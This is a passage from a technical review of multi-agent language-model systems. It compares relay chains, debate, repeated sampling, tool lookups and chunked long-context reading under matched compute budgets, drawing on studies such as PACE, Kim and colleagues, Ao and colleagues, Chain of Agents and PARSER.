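The experiment shows that dividing a task can protect against bad intermediate reasoning even when the evidence doesn't change. It doesn't test whether a pipeline helps a model that overlooks facts in a long document. Yu and colleagues' household tasks are closer to that situation, and short messages helped weaker models more than stronger ones, but the agents also made new observations. A direct test would give a pipeline and a single agent the same long document and total thinking budget, then vary the amount of irrelevant text.

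### Thinking, sampling and coordination

*PACE*, a study from November 2026, separates extra computation into longer thinking, repeated sampling and communication between agents. In repeated sampling, a model answers the same question several times without access to its other answers, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote picks the final answer.

Choi and colleagues' debate experiments show why debate should be compared with sampling several answers as well as with a single answer. *PACE* calculates that, on average across 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote among the agents' first answers, taken before any debate, scored 74.7% and used less computation. Debate seems to add 4.5 points when compared with a single answer, but it scored about 3 points below the vote.

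*PACE* also sets out what such a comparison can prove. If a single-agent method does at least as well as a multi-agent system while using no more resources, the comparison rules out a gain from coordination. To show that coordination helps, the single-agent method must have at least as many resources and still do worse. Researchers have to say which resources they matched in each comparison, such as thinking tokens, total tokens, money or tool calls.

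For a relay chain, one can calculate how large a vote would cost the same number of tokens. Suppose a prompt has c tokens and each reply has ℓ, so one independent answer costs c + ℓ. In a chain of n stages with source access, every stage reads the prompt and writes a reply, and every stage after the first also reads the previous reply. The total is n(c + ℓ) + (n − 1)ℓ, which is equivalent to

n + (n − 1)r independent answers, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ).

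If prompts and replies are equally long, r is one half, and a chain of five stages uses as many tokens as seven independent answers. The chain should therefore be more accurate than a vote among seven answers to justify its handoffs.

The *PACE* audit covers 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared when the single model could answer several times. Most of the 53 were small enough to be chance. The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than single models given repeated sampling or a matched budget. This average describes the chosen studies rather than the whole field, because six of the nine were sceptical audits and one study supplied more than a third of the configurations.

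Tran and Kiela's serial pipeline counts as longer thinking rather than coordination under the *PACE* definitions, because each call continues a single line of work. By the same logic, most relay chains with one model and unchanged evidence are a way of organising that model's thinking. Results about debate therefore provide little direct evidence about such chains. The narrower question for relay chains is whether a model reasons better in several short calls with written handoffs or in one long call.

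*PACE* notes that a limited model can gain from extra computation even when communication adds no information. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't predict whether a serial pipeline or a single agent will be more accurate when both use the same number of tokens.

The study's own experiment used Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy is well within chance. In a control where each agent read messages from debates about other questions, the score was 55.0%, so the content of the messages made little difference. Debate left the agents unanimously wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

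The experiment was also meant to test longer thinking, but the prompt for more thinking produced slightly shorter responses than the ordinary prompt. Tran and Kiela therefore provide much better evidence on the effect of longer thinking.

In another task, *PACE* divided the evidence among five agents. Each saw four shared clues that favoured a wrong option and two of the six clues that favoured the right one. After debating, they scored 18.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single call with all the clues scored 92.5% and used only 777 tokens. The agents mentioned all their private clues on just 6% of questions, so the group rarely had all the evidence.

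### Planning with tools

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested one single-agent and four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks. Their paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, is the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of the agent study they released in 2025. One of the benchmarks, PlanCraft, tests sequential planning with crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, where each action changes what the agent can do next. The single agent succeeded on 56.8% of tasks. The multi-agent designs ranged from 17.0%, when agents worked without communicating, to 34.6%, when a coordinator directed them and they could also talk to each other.

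Kim and colleagues give the example of making a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

The researchers gave teams and single agents the same maximum total number of iterations, so each agent in a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone. This probably made long sequences of actions harder to finish. They didn't match tokens, and the multi-agent systems used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many as the single agent, so a shortage of total computation is unlikely to explain the losses.

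None of the four designs was a relay chain, and every benchmark gave the agents feedback from their environment, so the study doesn't directly test added stages that bring no new information. PlanCraft comes closest because extra agents had little to discover. Its results suggest that dividing a task whose steps depend on each other can hurt performance even when every agent can see what it needs.

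A benchmark of financial analysis gave the opposite result, with a coordinated team scoring 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%. All systems had the same tools. In Kim and colleagues' example, the single agent searched one source after another in little depth, while the team divided up regulatory news, company filings and business operations. The team may have won because it found more evidence with the same tools, so this result can't show that extra stages help without new information.

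Some comparisons give the two sides different tools. *PACE* lists one in which a multi-agent system scored 96.51% and its baseline scored 57.0%. Tran and Kiela's test used no tools, so it is much more relevant to chains in which the evidence doesn't change.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. According to the published version, this threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of configurations on two further benchmarks, one for software engineering and one for command-line tasks. The reason may be the same as for reviewers of answers that are already mostly right.

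The threshold has exceptions on both sides, even in average scores. On WorkBench's office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9%, but a team without a coordinator scored 66.4%. On the command-line tasks, a single agent scored only 34.4%, and a coordinated team did worse, at 27.8%. Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

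## Stages that bring in new information

If relay chains lose accuracy because the last agent lacks information, supplying that information at a later stage should restore accuracy, and more work on the same message should help much less. Ao and colleagues tested this in both versions of their paper, first with lookups and searches, then with reviewers, only some of whom could read the original records. Chains that read a long text in parts also test this, because each stage receives text that the earlier ones did not.

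### What another signal can add

The principle is Corollary 9 in the March version of the paper. Let M be everything the last agent has received and S a further signal. Then

V(M, S) ≤ V(M),

because an ideal decision maker can always ignore S. If S is redundant, meaning that someone could produce it from M and chance alone, the two sides are equal for every loss. Rereading the message is the simplest case, since S is then M itself. If S is not redundant, the minimum risk is strictly lower for at least one decision problem. Under log loss, it falls by exactly I(Y; S | M).

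The guarantee is limited because the problems that get easier may not include choosing the right answer. Suppose the message leaves two options, A and B, with a 90% probability for B, and the agent consults a source that is right 80% of the time whichever option is correct. If the source supports A, the odds on B fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, but B is still more likely. An ideal reader therefore always answers B and keeps an accuracy of 90%, while a model that always follows the source drops to 80%. If the message had left the two options equally likely, the same source would have raised the best achievable accuracy from 50% to 80%.

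### Lookups and searches

The tool conditions in the March experiment include both kinds of case. On questions about made-up entities, which could not have been in any model's training data, accuracy was 24.3% without a lookup, about what guessing among four options would give, and 82.7% with one. If the agent answered correctly whenever it received a usable fact and guessed otherwise, the lookup returned a usable fact on about 77% of the questions.

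That gain is large but unsurprising, since the design gave the agent no other basis for an answer. It shows that the model can use a missing fact once it has one. The starting score is similar to the 22.5% of the five-agent relay, whose last agent probably lacked the question and its options. But the lookup supplied a fact, and no condition tested the relay with the question restored, so the result supports the missing-information explanation only indirectly.

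On MMLU, the tools brought no visible benefit.

| Condition on MMLU | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain agent without tools | 90.7% |
| Agent with Wikipedia | 87.2% |
| Two specialists, different sources | 89.8% |
| Two specialists, same source | 89.8% |

The Wikipedia agent scored 3.5 points below the plain agent, or about seven questions in 200. Extra information cannot raise the minimum risk, so the Wikipedia agent's excess risk must have been higher. The prompts may explain this, because Ao and colleagues told the plain agent to think step by step and the Wikipedia agent to give only a letter. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of searching Wikipedia and removing written reasoning, and the search may even have helped. The right baseline would be a letter-only agent without Wikipedia.

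One of the paper's charts shows a gain of 3.8 points that is not in the results table. If the chart's baseline was a letter-only agent, that agent would have scored 83.4%, but this is a guess.

The two pairs of specialists make a better comparison. The pair with different sources scored the same as the pair with identical sources, so there is no sign that a second source helped. The model could already answer most of these questions, and an encyclopedia article seldom provides the answer to a calculation or a detailed legal question. Both pairs scored 2.6 points higher than the single Wikipedia agent, but the variety of sources can't explain that lead, because the pair with identical sources had it too. The extra agent or a different prompt is a more likely cause.

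### Review with and without the records

The October revision has a smaller but much cleaner test, again set in the service centre that needs outside providers for some of its appointments. Each specialist sends a one-bit location report, which can name only the most likely provider, and a planner uses these reports to propose a complete assignment.

Ao and colleagues gave each proposal and the reports to two fresh reviewers. One worked only from these, while the other could also request complete records. Neither knew whether the proposal was right.

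| Procedure | Correct assignments | Further reads per case |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Review of the same reports | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Review with access to records | 8 of 8 | 2.25 |

In most studies of review, a reviewer can gain by catching a careless mistake, as the reviewers who could see only a question and an answer sometimes did. Here a reviewer could not gain this way on average, because the planner had always chosen an answer with the lowest possible chance of error given the reports. The researchers established this by listing every state of the records consistent with the reports and working out the probabilities. The planner's excess risk was therefore zero. The minimum risk averaged 45.4%, so an ideal reader of the reports would expect to get about 4.4 of the eight cases right. The reviewer with only the reports also reached this limit, and a reviewer could do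 better on average only by reading more than the reports.

In one setting, even a perfect planner can be wrong most of the time. There are four appointments, and one outside provider is enough. Each appointment has no provider with probability 40%, the most likely provider with probability 30%, and each of two others with probability 15%. If none of the four reports names a provider, the chance that all four appointments lack one is only 11%, so a solution very probably exists. But the planner has to name the provider, and its best guess is then right only 21% of the time. Reading the records one by one until a provider turns up takes about 2.1 reads on average and always gives the right answer.

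The test gives good evidence that the records supplied what was missing, because even an ideal reader of the reports had, by the calculation, less than a 1% chance of getting all eight cases right. Without that calculation, eight cases would prove little. Access to records changed the result in only three of them, and a reviewer who succeeds 69% of the time would still get all eight right about once in twenty attempts. The test gives much weaker evidence about how reliably a language model would find the relevant facts in real files, which may be long, out of date or contradictory.

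Related tests in the revision gave similar results. Coordinators who could read records before their first decision got all 108 decisions right, across 36 assignments with three reporting designs each. The reports still affected how many further reads the coordinators needed. In the 24 assignments with identical workloads, they needed an average of 1.46 when every report named a likely provider, 1.58 when every report indicated only whether any provider was available, and 1.00 with a planned mixture of the two.

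### Chains that read a long text in parts

*Chain of Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed a chain of agents for texts too long for one model to read. A program cuts the text into chunks and gives one to each worker agent. The worker also receives the question and the previous worker's message, and writes an updated message. After the last chunk, a manager agent answers the question using only the final message.

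In a blog post also called *Chain of Agents*, Zhang and Sun (2025) illustrate the method with the question "Who is the grandchild of A?" In the second chunk, A's child is B, and in the fourth, B's child is C. The third worker finds nothing relevant in its chunk and passes on the message it received. The fourth combines that message with its own chunk and concludes that the grandchild is C.

Each chunk acts like a new outside signal for the worker that receives it, so information about the answer can increase along the chain. But an ideal reader of the whole text would already have every chunk, so by Proposition 6 the chain can't beat that reader. The chain can, though, beat a real model that can't take in the whole text or reads it badly.

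The original results came from models with short context windows, which limit how much text a model can read at once. NarrativeQA is a set of questions about books and film scripts averaging about 72,000 words. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with a reference answer. Google's text-bison scored 11.96 when it read only as much as fitted into 8,000 tokens, 14.20 when it read passages chosen by a search program, and 25.26 in the chain. Much of the chain's gain probably came from reading more of each text.

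Claude 3 Opus has a window of 200,000 tokens, so it can be compared with the chain without that advantage. On the texts that fitted into its window, it scored 7.23 alone and 24.38 in the chain. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to models losing focus in long inputs. That can't be the full explanation, because Opus scored only 5.86 on average when it read a selection of passages no longer than 8,000 tokens. Scoring by word overlap also penalises long answers, even correct ones, so the chain may have gained partly by answering more briefly.

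Later tests with newer models are less favourable to chains. *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared MemAgent with models that read the whole text. MemAgent is a successor to Chain-of-Agents in which one model reads the text in chunks and rewrites a short memory after each one. The questions came from HotpotQA and required facts from several paragraphs. All models in the paper's table reasoned before they answered, except MemAgent, which worked through its memory updates instead.

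| Text length (tokens) | Qwen3.5-4B, whole text | Qwen3.5-4B, MemAgent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80.5% | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| 112,000 | 74.2% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| 448,000 | 46.1% | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| 896,000 | 31.3% | 72.9% | 78.9% |

The chain helped the small model on very long texts, but the much larger DeepSeek model, working without a chain, did better at every length shown. The comparison also favours the chain, because Li and colleagues trained MemAgent on HotpotQA questions and had to extend Qwen's window beyond its normal 262,000 tokens for the two longest texts. On a second benchmark, not used in training, MemAgent averaged 60.6%, while the same model reading the whole text averaged 75.5% and trailed only at 896,000 tokens.

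Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* that, beyond some length, a system that splits the text does better than a single model if the single model's loss grows faster than in proportion to the length and the loss per chunk stays below a fixed limit. Their workers read in parallel, but the argument applies to a chain if its handoffs meet the same limit. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on HotpotQA, that length seems to be more than 896,000 tokens, at least when the comparison is MemAgent with the small model. *SagaScale* (2026) similarly reports that, on questions about novels, GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models did better with the full text than any system that searched it in several steps.

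Workers that read new chunks can also lose what earlier workers found. In *PARSER*'s controlled tests, both sequential systems lost accuracy when more irrelevant text separated two necessary facts, because there were then more rewrites that could drop the first fact. Their accuracy also fell sharply when the facts appeared in reverse order. In the grandchild example, a worker that reads that B's child is C before anyone has mentioned B has little reason to keep that fact. *PARSER* avoids this by having a lead agent repeatedly question the readers of every chunk, so a fact that seemed irrelevant in one round is still available in the next. Its accuracy hardly changed in these tests.

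Reordering the chunks can recover some of the loss. *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) placed related chunks close together, starting from the one most similar to the question. On multiple-choice questions about books, this raised Qwen-3-14B's score from 24.9% to 30.3% and GPT-4.1's from 82.8% to 85.1%. The text was the same in both orders, so the gain came from the agents losing less of it or using it better.

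Using fewer, larger chunks can also help. In *Tree of Agents* (2025), Chain-of-Agents correctly answered 25.3% of questions about detective stories with chunks of 4,000 tokens, 45.0% with 16,000 and 40.0% with 32,000. Larger chunks mean fewer handoffs but give each worker more to read, which may explain the drop at 32,000. With very small windows, a chain can do worse than a single call that leaves out most of the text. In *Graph of Agents* (2025), Chain-of-Agents with Llama 3.1 8B and 2,000-token windows had an average word-overlap score of 38.54, compared with 43.86 for a single call with the same window.

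### Telling a new signal from a restatement

A tool call brings in new information only if its output still depends on the right answer when everything the receiving agent already has is held fixed. The output can look new even when it does not meet this condition.

A unit test is a small program that checks whether a piece of code gives the expected result. Suppose a customer wants prices that fall exactly halfway between two cents to be rounded to the even cent, but the instructions don't mention this. A test written by the customer would fail code that always rounds halfway prices up, revealing a requirement that no rereading of the instructions could. If an agent writes the test from the same instructions, the test will probably require halfway prices to be rounded up, and the wrong code will pass. Running the agent's test can still expose a programming mistake, but an ideal reader could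 have found that mistake by working through the code. In that case, the test reduces excess risk and leaves the minimum risk unchanged.

Ao and colleagues count feedback from running code as an outside signal. Whether it really is one may not matter much for a real model, since running the code is often far more reliable than having the model predict the result. But it does matter for which errors tests can catch, because tests based on the same misunderstanding of the task as the code won't reveal that misunderstanding, however many are run.

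Repeating a search with the same words in an unchanged database returns the same pages, so an agent that still has those pages learns nothing. If an earlier stage left out the crucial sentence, the repeated search restores it. This helps the last agent in the same way as giving it access to the original source, but the chain as a whole has no more evidence than it once had. A different query, or the same query after the database has changed, can bring in new information. Two websites that copied the same press release count as one source, even if their wording differs.

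When the same model answers the same question again, it adds no new information, even if it corrects a mistake. A model trained on different data is a less clear case. It may supply an obscure fact that the first model lacks. Its answer then works much like a lookup, except that the first model has no source page to check it against.

Builders can test whether a signal helps by replacing it. They can give the second specialist a copy of the first one's source, as in the MMLU experiment, or swap the search result for an equally long one about another question. If accuracy stays the same, any gain came from something other than the original content. Builders also have to keep the prompt and the amount of reasoning the same, which the comparison between the plain agent and the Wikipedia agent did not do.
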